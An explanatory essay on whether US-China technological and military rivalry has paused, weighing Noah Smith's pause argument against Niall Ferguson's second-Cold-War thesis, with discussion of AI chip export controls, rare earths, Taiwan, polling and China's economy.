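# Is the US-China Technology and Military Rivalry Postponed? The Pause Argument, the Second Cold War Framing and AI

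## The dispute and its background

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and trade heavily with each other. Since about 2018, American governments have also treated China as their country's main long-term rival in security, technology and economics, a policy usually called strategic competition. The two governments stepped back from a tariff war in 2025, and analysts have since disagreed about whether the rivalry is continuing or both sides have postponed it.

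One week in November 2026 helps show why they disagree. On Monday 16 November the US Department of Commerce filed a rule requiring a licence for advanced American AI chips in overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. President Donald Trump left for Asia the same day, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That day Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and Trump's assurance that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem".

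The Treasury helped to negotiate the calm with China and also had a hand in the new chip restriction, so a split between hawks in one department and dealmakers in another doesn't fully explain the two policies. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI). White & Case's *United States and China Agree to Partially De-escalate April Tariffs* lists the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as one of the two American representatives in the trade talks with China.

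The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *The U.S.-China competition is on pause*, argued that both countries had simply decided to set their rivalry aside and deal with problems at home. The historian Niall Ferguson had declared in 2020 that "we are in Cold War II", a line that Fair Observer's *Cold War II Has No Script* (2026) quotes and disputes. The China specialist Ryan Hass takes a position between the two. His Brookings essay, *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*, accepts that escalation has paused but treats the pause as a way to buy time. Each leader keeps things quiet while his country works to reduce its dependence on the other, which Hass calls building insulation.

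Some analysts would drop the word "pause". In *The K-Shaped U.S.-China Relationship*, Julian Gewirtz (2026) describes diplomacy between the leaders intensifying while competition deepens, like the two diverging arms of the letter K. Ian Bremmer (2026) thought in August 2026 that the calm might be ending because AI and semiconductors were moving faster than diplomacy. Chinese state media do not claim that the rivalry is over either. According to Beijing Review's *Cooperation amid competition* (2026), strategic competition remained after the September 2026 summit in Washington, but there was a greater understanding that both countries have an interest in stability.

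Much AI policy depends on who is right. A government that believes it is in a race has reason to resist limits on its own AI companies and to distrust any agreement about dangerous systems. It has less reason to do either if the race is on hold.

### What "postponed" can mean

A rivalry is postponed when both states put off competing even though the causes of their conflict remain. If only one side holds back, that is a concession. Postponement also differs from détente, in which rivals deliberately ease tensions but remain rivals. Under détente, two governments can sign agreements and still compete as hard as before.

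Whether the US-China rivalry has been postponed depends on what the two countries would have to stop doing. States compete in their goals, in their actions toward each other and in what they build, and they can stop one of these without stopping the others.

| What the two governments would stop | Evidence for a postponement | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims: trying to outdo each other | Official strategies drop the goal of a lead over the rival; leaders make commitments that would be costly to break | Leaders, laws and plans still set a lead over the rival as the goal |
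| Conduct: acting against each other | Both lift or suspend tariffs, export restrictions and sanctions, and add no new ones; military pressure falls | New restrictions, stricter enforcement or more military pressure, however friendly the summits |
| Build-up: adding capabilities for the contest | Spending and output in weapons, chips and computing power fall below earlier plans | Programmes continue on schedule or speed up |

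Aims are the hardest of these to observe, because friendly statements are easy to make and officials in the same government say different things. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Three days before the meeting, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, had called China "our foremost enemy" when he welcomed the chip rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Changes in vocabulary can also mislead. As Hass points out in the Brookings essay, the phrase "great power competition" does not appear in Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy, yet technological and economic competition with China remains central to it. Hass would look instead for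 signals that require the sender to give something up, such as regular contact between the two militaries, or a joint promise never to let AI agents launch strategic attacks on the other side's critical infrastructure.

Conduct is easier to see, but it can be misread in two ways. Existing tariffs can stay in place after escalation stops, so an end to escalation is not necessarily an end to hostile measures. Restraint is also hard to detect. ABC News reported Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, for fear of a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the calm changed American behaviour in a way that a count of new rules would not show.

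A build-up does not always show that the rivalry is continuing. Chip factories and warships take years to build, so what a country finishes in 2026 may reflect decisions made before any pause. Companies also build data centres because they expect to make money. The evidence is strongest where a government pays for a capability with the rival in mind, such as rare-earth refineries and stockpiles in the United States or advanced chip production in China.

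The theories also differ on build-up. Smith and Hass would both expect quiet conduct, so a lasting truce would not show which of them is right. But if the two countries are buying time, they should be working harder than before to escape each other's leverage. In Hass's scenario, the side that cuts its dependence faster comes out ahead. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) supports the buying-time reading for China, describing Beijing as strengthening its long-term position to compete with the United States rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump.

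### AI, chips, rare earths and Taiwan

AI matters to economic power because the same system can do useful work in many industries. A model that writes software or helps to design a drug raises the output of every company that uses it well. AI also matters to military power, because armies too have software to write, supplies to move and large amounts of data to interpret. In setting out the American case for restricting chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) listed uses that included faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics, as well as autonomous military systems. No clean line separates civilian from military AI, and much of the technology comes from private companies.

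The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Training one takes an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, with small adjustments to the model's internal numbers at each step to improve its outputs. Engineers spread this work across thousands of specialised chips running in parallel. After training, the model needs more chips to answer users. The computing power for both jobs is called compute.

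Compute is the easiest AI input for a government to restrict, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make well, while ideas and code cross borders in seconds. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the manufacturing. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the United States used its hold over these chokepoints as a weapon.

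The United States uses export controls to restrict China's access to technology. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and a company must apply for a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or for certain uses. A separate register, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that face extra restrictions. American rules also cover some products made abroad, so Washington can control some sales even when neither the factory nor the buyer is in the United States. Renting chips is harder to control than selling them, because a Chinese company that uses chips in Malaysia over the internet does not import them. The November 2026 rule was an attempt to close that gap.

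China has leverage over rare earths, as the United States does over chips. Rare earths are a group of metals used to make powerful magnets for electric motors, electronics and weapons. Once mined, the ores need difficult chemical processing to separate the metals, and China dominates this refining. The Chinese government also requires export licences, so it can slow deliveries to a particular country or industry without announcing an embargo. Gewirtz observes that the licensing system preserves this leverage even while exports flow, and cites reports that several Chinese suppliers with valid licences refused to ship to American customers for fear of repercussions from Beijing.

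Hass notes in the Brookings essay that the United States also relies on China for batteries, drug ingredients and refined lithium and graphite, while China needs American software, aircraft engines, high-end machinery and ethane for its chemical industry. Either government can therefore hurt the other quickly, but it can expect retaliation.

Taiwan is the only flashpoint central to both the military and the technological rivalry. The People's Republic of China claims the self-governing island as its territory. The United States recognised the People's Republic as China's sole legitimate government in 1979, but it keeps unofficial ties with Taiwan and sells it arms. Trump approved an $11 billion sale in his second term. A Chinese attack or blockade is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Such a war could cut off the chips that the American lead in AI depends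 on, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, including those that Nvidia designs.

### From 2018 to August 2025

For about four decades after Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, American presidents mostly sought closer ties with China, and Congress granted it permanent normal trade relations in 2000. Relations worsened in the 2010s over the South China Sea, espionage and trade. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the National Defense Strategy* (2018) formalized the shift. It replaced terrorism with competition between states as the first concern of national security, and described China as a "strategic competitor" seeking regional dominance in the near term and global pre-eminence later. It listed AI among the technologies for winning future wars. It also set a goal of "transparency and non-aggression" in military relations with China, so its planners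 did not think competition ruled out attempts to keep the peace.

Trade followed the same course. The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3% in 2016 to 19% by early 2021, the economist Chad Bown writes in EconoFact's *Assessing the Impact of the Liberation Day Tariffs* (2025). China retaliated, but it had fewer goods to tax because it sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). That imbalance helps explain why export restrictions, especially on rare earths, later became a more effective way for China to retaliate.

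Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021, continued the competition and shifted its focus to technology. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced controls that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls a landmark in relations between the two countries. The controls stopped leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited China's ability to make its own by requiring licences for equipment bound for Chinese factories that produced logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, with similar thresholds for memory chips. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence. American citizens and companies needed a licence to give such factories any help.

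The bureau justified all this by citing military uses and human rights abuses. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had gone further the month before and stated an aim to outdo a rival. The United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in CSIS's *Seismic Shift*). Both governments were also building up technology at home. Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act that summer, with about $53 billion for the American semiconductor industry, and since 2017 China had been following a national plan to lead in AI by 2030.

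When Trump returned to office in January 2025, many analysts expected a harder version of his first term, and for a few months they were right. In April each government raised its new tariffs on the other's goods to 125%, on top of earlier duties. China also blacklisted American companies and restricted exports of rare earths and magnets. At talks in Geneva in May, both governments cut the April tariffs to 10%, and China suspended its April blacklistings for 90 days. Many other tariffs stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service lists a 20% American tariff on all Chinese goods, 25% on steel, aluminium and cars, and the duties dating from 2018, while China kept retaliatory tariffs of 10 to 15% on selected American products.

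Part of the dispute is why the two countries stepped back. Hass said Trump changed course because escalation had brought retaliation and no surrender. If so, the calm results from mutual vulnerability and should last about as long as that vulnerability does. Smith emphasized domestic politics, citing an exhausted public and a distracted elite in the United States, and a Chinese leadership occupied with its economy. Such a pause could end with a change of mood or president, even if neither country had become less dependent on the other.

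The negotiators met again in Stockholm that summer. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the suspension for another 90 days from 12 August 2025. Smith published the pause argument six days later.

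## Niall Ferguson's argument that a second Cold War has begun

Niall Ferguson is a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and the biographer of Henry Kissinger, who ran American détente policy towards the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Ferguson dates the start of a second Cold War, between the United States and China, to about 2018. The comparison was unpopular among specialists at the time, and most contributors to a 2018 roundtable, *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?*, rejected it as misleading or overwrought. In *How to Use and Misuse History in Cold War II With China*, Ferguson (2024) called the idea "fast becoming conventional wisdom".

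Ferguson often cites Henry Kissinger in support. When Ferguson asked him in Beijing in November 2019 whether a new cold war had begun, Kissinger said the two countries were in its "foothills". A year later he changed this to "mountain passes", and in 2022 he said the second cold war would be more dangerous than the first. Kissinger had helped open American relations with Communist China, so he had little reason to exaggerate their collapse. Still, his opinion can't settle whether the US-China rivalry resembles the US-Soviet one.

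### What the two rivalries share

Ferguson doesn't claim that the two Cold Wars are identical. He has written that the two world wars also differed, yet were similar enough that nobody argues about their names. Peter Robinson read that passage aloud when he interviewed Ferguson for the Hoover Institution in 2023. In the same interview, Ferguson cited George Orwell, who in 1945 used "cold war" for a "peace that is no peace" between nuclear-armed powers.

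In his London School of Economics lecture *Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan*, Ferguson (2023) grouped the similarities between the two Cold Wars under four headings. The economic contest includes the dollar's dominance and access to semiconductors, which he called "the new oil". The geopolitical contest covers Taiwan, the South China Sea and China's infrastructure projects abroad. On ideology, he contrasted liberal human rights with Xi Jinping's Marxist-Leninist "struggle for a new era". The technological contest includes AI, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles.

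His 2024 article adds that the tariff war of 2018 grew into a contest over technology, which both American parties backed. Ferguson recalls a map of the countries that had bought 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and those that had banned it. To him it looked like a Cold War map, with two blocs and a group of non-aligned countries.

Ferguson also looks for counterparts to the first Cold War's crises. He sees Ukraine as the new Korea, a war that makes Americans realize how serious the rivalry is and then settles into stalemate. Taiwan could become the new Cuba with the roles reversed, with China blockading a nearby island and the United States having to decide whether to run the blockade. Ferguson drew predictions from these parallels. In May 2024 he inferred from the Korean parallel that there would be an armistice in Ukraine in 2025, but the year ended without one. In 2023 he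 thought a Taiwan crisis was highly likely before the end of the decade, which is still several years away.

### The difference he grants

Trade is the largest difference that Ferguson accepts between the US-China rivalry and the first Cold War. He said on the World Economic Forum's podcast at Davos in early 2026 that the United States has a far larger economic relationship with China than it ever had with the Soviet Union, whose economy was "pretty much closed". He called the Cold War comparison "only a rough approximation".

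But he doesn't think trade prevents a cold war. In the 2024 article he argued that lopsided trade helped to cause this one. China's share of the total US trade deficit peaked at 48% in 2015, as manufacturing jobs moved to Chinese cities. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 35% in 2002 to 52% in 2013 and 82% in 2022. But according to Ferguson's lecture slides, China's share of the deficit had dropped to 32% by 2021, while American opinion kept getting worse. Something other than the trade imbalance must explain much of that later change. Two candidates from the same slides are China's handling of COVID-19 and its aggressive "wolf-warrior" diplomacy.

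Interdependence also changes how the rivals can use trade against each other. The United States could shut out Soviet goods with little harm to its own economy, but it could not do the same to China in 2025, when China responded to American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports.

Another difference is the size of China's economy, which Ferguson thinks makes the new contest harder for Washington. The Soviet economy never exceeded 44% of the American one, while China's overtook America's in 2014 on a measure that adjusts for lower Chinese prices. That measure is a reasonable guide to how many ships or soldiers China can pay for at home, but it overstates what China can buy abroad, including advanced chips. In the Hoover Institution interview, Ferguson added that China can learn much more about American society than the Soviets could, because far more Chinese citizens live in the United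 States and so much information is online.

### Why he thinks AI raises the danger

Ferguson (2026) made his fullest case about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper dated 2 June 2026. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and the other between the United States and China. He puts the number of companies at perhaps five, but allows for as few as two or as many as a dozen. His nine constraints on the AI race include training data, chips, electricity, skilled engineers, investors' money and public hostility to data centres, but not American regulation.

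Ferguson compares the companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no authority can police. He argues that the leading American companies would have less need to behave like the Mafia if the governments competed less frantically.

Ferguson worries more about the race between the United States and China. His reasoning starts from Mythos, a model that the American AI company Anthropic announced in 2026. Mythos could find security flaws that people had missed for years, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. An attacker needs only one such flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them. A country that gets such a model first may therefore be able, for a time, to attack much better than its rival can defend.

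Ferguson estimated that the United States would have this advantage for at least six months. He compared the period to 1945–49, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect. He argued that Chinese leaders cannot be sure Washington will hold back, especially when the Trump administration's stated goal is "global AI dominance", and that they might decide to act before the Americans use their lead.

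Taiwan would be the obvious place to do so, because control of TSMC would give China the advanced chips it lacks. Following his Hoover colleague Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that China might not need to invade or blockade the island. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist.

Ferguson gives a coherent account of how a technological lead could cause a war, but he has little evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. He cites an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's State Security, calling for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. A government that planned only to defend itself and catch up could say the same. The atomic precedent also gives him little support, because Stalin faced a real American monopoly and responded by building a bomb.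 As of early December 2026, China had neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan.

Ferguson also quotes Anthropic's forecast that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Later in the paper he writes as if TSMC's factories already provided that advantage, so the figure supports his argument less than it appears to.

Ferguson describes some dangers that don't depend on Beijing's intentions, such as criminals or rogue regimes using advanced models to design biological weapons or attack the payments system. He also expects AI to make war deadlier by making weapons more accurate. He thinks press reports exaggerated AI's part in the American war against Iran but will have frightened America's adversaries anyway.

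### Nuclear arms control as a model

Ferguson wants the United States and China to move straight to the arms control stage of a cold war, without first going through a Cuban missile crisis. They would use their shared dominance of advanced AI to stop Mythos-level models from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb. AI companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. To show what happens without restraint, he points out that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 nuclear power reactors.

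He sees one big difference in timing. The Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up with the United States in strategic weapons, whereas China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. But Beijing could easily conclude instead that limits agreed today would make the American lead permanent. The closest precedent from the years of the American nuclear monopoly is discouraging, since Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, Washington's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy.

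Negotiating an agreement could also take too long. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. At anything like that pace, many other countries and companies would have comparable models before the two governments agreed on a text.

Verification would also be harder, because American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos but satellites can't detect a copied computer file. Inspectors might instead count chips and data centres, which are easier to find, but Ferguson doesn't propose a method in his paper. He also doubts that Trump or his successor has the skill to negotiate such a deal.

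### How well the analogy fits

Thomas Christensen, a Columbia University political scientist, handled relations with China at the State Department from 2006 to 2008. He accepts that the competition is real and dangerous, but argued in *No New Cold War* (2020) that it lacks three things that made the first Cold War so violent: a worldwide struggle over ideology, separate economic blocs and opposing alliance systems. The Cold War analogy is strongest on technology and weakest on trade and alliances.

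| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideology | Both tried to win other countries over to their systems | The systems differ sharply, but China makes little effort to export its own | Partial |
| Blocs | Two military alliances faced each other in Europe | The United States has many allies; China's only formal one is North Korea | Poor |
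| Proxy wars | Korea, Vietnam, Angola | Ukraine is the main candidate, and a disputed one | Weak |
| Trade | Very little | Large, and costly for either side to cut off | Poor |
| Nuclear balance | Rough parity in long-range missiles by the late 1960s | China has fewer weapons but is adding them quickly | Partial |
| Technology | Nuclear missiles and satellites | AI, chips, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles | Close |

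Christensen's main point is that the Cold War features missing from the US-China rivalry worked together, which a simple count of similarities and differences would miss. If the United States and China led rival blocs with separate economies and opposed ideologies, their contest would spread from the seas of East Asia to the land borders between their allies, like those in Korea and Berlin during the Cold War. China could also arm friendly forces in regions that its own military could not reach.

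Without those blocs, clashes are most likely at sea. Christensen draws here on the political scientist Øystein Tunsjø, who expects maritime clashes to be more frequent than those of the Cold War but easier to contain, because stretches of water are hard to seize and hold. Christensen makes an exception for Taiwan, which is a tempting target for invasion. The argument is therefore least reassuring about Taiwan, which is also what Ferguson worries about most.

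Ideology is harder to judge. In December 2017 Xi told a meeting of foreign political parties that China does not "export" its model or ask other countries to copy it. Christensen (2021) observed in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War* that Beijing cares less about how other countries govern themselves than about their attitude to Communist Party rule, China's territorial claims and trade. Ferguson is right that Xi uses the language of Marxist-Leninist struggle, but that language is better evidence of how Xi wants to rule China than of what he wants from other countries. Washington has also toned down the ideological contest. Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy treats China mainly as an economic competitor, according to *Convergence Amid Divergence* (2025).

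Christensen counted more than 60 countries with American alliances or security partnerships. China was a bigger economic partner than the United States for several of the most important ones in Asia, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, which gave them good reason to avoid choosing a side.

He wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that war gives Ferguson his best answer. Trade with China has helped Russia to keep fighting while the West arms Ukraine. In the Hoover Institution interview, Ferguson went further and said that Vladimir Putin would not have invaded without a "green light" from Xi. Outsiders cannot check what the two men agreed in private. Russia also has its own nuclear arsenal and its own reasons for the war, which make it an unusual proxy for China.

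Some of Christensen's evidence also supports Ferguson. Christensen reports Tunsjø's finding that the distribution of power resembles the Cold War's, because China is far stronger than any third country, as the Soviet Union was. Christensen partly agrees, but he thinks ideology, trade and alliances matter more for how dangerous the rivalry becomes.

Ferguson's remark about the two world wars therefore answers the objection that the rivalries differ in some respects, but not Christensen's objection that this rivalry lacks the Cold War's defining features. The United States and China are in a cold war if the term means only Orwell's armed peace between nuclear powers, but not if it also requires rival blocs with separate economies. Under the first definition, India and Pakistan might be in one too.

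### An uneasy peace or an Olympic contest

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, agrees with Ferguson that two powers now dominate the world. In his 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Age of Uneasy Peace", he expected other states to form loose alliances, siding with the United States on some issues and with China on others. He also expected nuclear weapons to keep the two powers from open war. His account explains well why a country might rely on American troops for its defence and on Chinese customers for its exports. That arrangement gets harder to maintain if Washington or Beijing makes countries choose a single supplier for their chips or networks.

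In a March 2026 commentary for RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, Pu Xiaoyu of the University of Nevada, Reno, compares the rivalry to the Olympic Games. The two countries compete in many events, a win in one can make up for a loss in another, and both want the Games to continue. China is strong in manufacturing, for example, and the United States in finance and alliances. Pu calls the recent calm "tactical risk management" by two governments preparing for a long competition, rather than reconciliation.

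Pu's Olympic comparison fits trade better than Ferguson's Cold War comparison does, but it fits export controls poorly, because Olympic teams do not usually try to keep equipment from their rivals. Pu concedes that it would also fail in a war. He and Ferguson disagree most about whether one area of competition can decide the whole rivalry. Pu thinks it cannot, but Ferguson fears that a lead in AI could leave the other side's computer systems defenceless, at least for a while, in which case success in manufacturing would do little to compensate.

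### How a cold war can contain a détente

The calm since 2025 doesn't disprove Ferguson's thesis, because the first Cold War continued after a long period of détente. In *Kissinger and the True Meaning of Détente* (2024), available on the Hoover Institution's website, he describes détente as a way to keep a cold war from turning hot. It also gave the United States time to recover from Vietnam and its economic troubles. Ryan Hass views the present calm similarly, except that he sees both governments using it to gain time.

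Ferguson raised the idea of détente before relations improved, writing in June 2022 that the United States might soon need it (Ferguson, 2022). That October, he credited détente with preventing open war between the superpowers during the first Cold War and thought it might work again with China (Ferguson, 2022). When Joe Biden met Xi in California in November 2023, Ferguson called the meeting a "cold war summit" and compared it to Richard Nixon's 1973 meeting with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, according to The American Spectator's *Niall Ferguson*.

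By November 2025 Ferguson believed that Trump was moving towards détente, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which paraphrased him without quoting him directly (*Niall Ferguson*, 2025). In a *Free Press* column before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he found it odd that détente should return under Trump, since Ronald Reagan had built his career on attacking it. The summit did not satisfy him, and in the June paper he wrote that Trump might sound conciliatory but his administration's posture "remains antagonistic", above all on AI.

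This flexibility is a weakness, because if hostile acts count as evidence of a cold war and friendly ones count as détente within it, nothing that happens can prove the thesis wrong. In the 2024 article, Ferguson himself advised historians to frame their hypotheses so that "some empirical verification" is possible, but it is unclear what evidence would count against his own.

The most useful evidence would come from the two countries' aims and build-up. During a détente within a cold war, both countries would probably act with more restraint but keep the same aims and continue preparing for the contest. If both governments stopped seeking a lead and cut back their build-up, Ferguson's description would no longer fit. If only one did so, it would look more like the cold war had ended and that country had lost.

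Arms agreements are a weaker test because détente produces them too, so their terms matter. In the late 1980s, when Reagan was ready to give up all intermediate-range nuclear missiles if the Soviets did the same, Secretary of State George Shultz told critics, "We're beyond détente now." A US-China deal to give up a whole class of AI-enabled weapons, or a lasting settlement over Taiwan, would also go beyond détente, but a hotline or another round of talks would not.

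The thesis could also fail if American allies routinely bought their most sensitive technology from China and China's partners routinely bought theirs from the United States. The two blocs on Ferguson's Huawei map would then disappear, and the world would look more like the one Yan described, even if Washington and Beijing still disliked each other. A war between the United States and China would also make "Cold War" the wrong label.

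## Noah Smith's argument that the competition is on pause

Niall Ferguson can fit the calm since 2025 into his cold war theory by calling it a détente. Noah Smith's explanation is easier to check because he gave reasons why the two governments eased off, and polls and economic statistics provide evidence on most of them.

Smith had long seen the rivalry much as Ferguson does. In *2024 could be the pivotal year for Cold War 2* (2024), published in his newsletter Noahpinion, he used "Cold War 2" for a world splitting into two camps, with China, Russia and Iran loosely aligned against the United States. He had already identified both problems behind his later argument. China's property collapse had ended three decades of rapid growth, he wrote, and political turmoil in the United States threatened to stop it from competing. But in 2024 he didn't expect these troubles to produce a truce. He thought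 economic weakness would make China's camp less menacing only slowly, while American turmoil might leave China "a free hand in Asia".

### From spheres of influence to a mutual pause

Smith's essay of 18 August 2025 opens by recalling that during the Biden years he was convinced that competition between the US and China and their allies would shape the next decade or two. Xi Jinping seemed determined to make China the dominant power, and both Trump's first administration and Biden's had made competing with China a main goal. The two countries had territorial flashpoints, opposed political systems and rival technology industries. A flood of cheap Chinese exports after the pandemic, which Smith calls the Second China Shock, threatened manufacturers everywhere else.

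Smith doubted the common prediction that the US-China contest would grow fiercer when Trump returned to office. Trump had opposed the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, and had denounced Biden's industrial policies, which Smith thought gave the United States a chance in chips and electric cars. Well-known China hawks such as Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, seemed to have lost their place in his circle.

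Smith first concluded that Trump had made the United States neutral. The president seemed to him to be reviving an idea of Charles Lindbergh, the aviator who campaigned against American entry into the Second World War, that the great powers would divide the world into regional spheres of influence, with Asia going to China and Europe to Russia. Seven months into the new term, Smith was instead "starting to gravitate" to the view that the United States and China had "mutually decided" on a pause. He attributed it to "popular exhaustion and elite distraction" in the United States and economic problems in China.

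Smith's first explanation, that Trump means to leave Asia to China, is hard to reconcile with the tariff war of April 2025, which a president with that aim had little reason to start. The explanation fits Trump's approach to Taiwan better. In *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, written in early 2026, Evan Medeiros reported that Trump wanted to negotiate American arms sales to the island with Beijing. No president would do that if he thought Taiwan's defence was none of China's business.

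The two explanations also differ on what comes next. If the United States had accepted a Chinese sphere of influence, it would stay out of Asia even after its domestic troubles passed, whereas a pause should end with those troubles.

The hardest part of the claim to establish is that the pause is mutual. Two preoccupied governments could each ease off without agreeing to anything, and each would then have to guess whether the other had really done so. Or only one could ease off, as Medeiros thinks the United States did.

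### American voters and the Iran war

Americans feel less hostile to China than they did. In a July 2026 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, they gave China an average rating of 39 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from a record low of 26 in August 2024. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, also reports that 57% wanted friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40% wanted to limit the growth of China's power. Clancy (2026), in *Americans' views of China have warmed in recent years*, reports that Pew Research Center polling also shows views have warmed since 2021, though they are still mostly negative.

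The Chicago Council's question about Taiwan comes closer to the exhaustion Smith meant than warmth does. In 2021, 52% of Americans favoured using US troops if China invaded the island, but only 38% did in 2026.

Public opinion may have followed Trump's China policy rather than driven it. Kafura notes that the change in opinion matches the direction of Trump's policy since he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. But Democrats, who seldom take their cues from Trump, warmed to China more than Republicans did. Their average rating of the country rose from 29 to 45, while the Republican average rose from 20 to 31. Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement, Trump's most loyal supporters, like the new policy least, and 63% of them still want to limit China's power.

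The war with Iran seems to support "elite distraction" but contradict "focus on domestic issues". It began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that they hoped would end the war. By early December the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes and the United States said it was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

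St. George (2026) reported in *New poll shows two-thirds of Americans say war with Iran has not* that two-thirds of Americans told AP-NORC in July that the war with Iran had not been worthwhile. By November 71% wanted Congress to pass a law ending it, according to Lange's *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (2026). The government kept fighting, and four days after the midterm elections Euronews (2026) reported further strikes in *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*. The war began six months after Smith's essay, so it can't have caused the pause he described, but it may have given Washington another reason to avoid trouble with China.

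Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms on 3 November, taking about 255 of the 435 House seats according to an estimate in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). According to a later count in *How Democrats broke into Republican America* (Hindustan Times, 2026), they took nine Senate seats from Republicans, the most since 1958. The same article reports that Trump's approval was 30% shortly before the vote and that 84% of the electorate named the economy as the top issue.

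If Smith's theory is right, we would expect voters to care most about the economy, but American voters usually do. In 2022 inflation reached its highest rate in four decades, yet the Biden administration still introduced its landmark chip controls a month before that year's midterms. Since trouble at home didn't pause the competition then, something else must help to explain the pause in 2025, whether that was Trump's own preferences or China's ability to hurt the American economy in return.

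### China's slowdown and Xi's political calendar

The Chinese economy has weakened since Smith wrote, when the latest official figure for annual growth was 5.2%. Growth was 4.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5% in the third, the bottom of the government's target range, according to Xinhua's *High-frequency data show improving trend in Chinese economy in October* (2026). In the summer of 2025, consumer prices were already flat and factory prices had been falling for almost three years. Falling prices cut companies' revenue while their debts stay the same, and they give customers a reason to wait before buying.

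*China's economy remains broadly stable in October* (People's Daily, 2026) and *China Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4% as Investment Decline Deepens* (EconoTimes, 2026) show how weak spending and property had become by October 2026. *China's economy generally stable in October, powered by innovation, industrial upgrading* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports better results from factories. Together, the figures show that the older sources of growth are shrinking while advanced technology is expanding fast.

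| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property development investment (January to October) | −21.6% | EconoTimes |
| Fixed-asset investment (buildings, infrastructure, machinery) | −8.1% | People's Daily |
| Retail sales | +0.4% | People's Daily |
| Industrial output | +4.8% | People's Daily |
| High-tech manufacturing output | +17.6% | Zhang and Wang |
| Value of contracts won for computing and data infrastructure | +45.4% | Xinhua |
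| Capital investment in frontier fields such as AI and humanoid robots | +307.4% | Xinhua |

Xinhua gives no amounts, so the last increase may be from a small base. The table is still a problem for Smith's argument, because much of the growth is in computing, robots and AI, which the two countries also compete over. Smith treats China's work on its economy as an alternative to competing with the United States, but Beijing can put its economic problems first without slowing its build-up.

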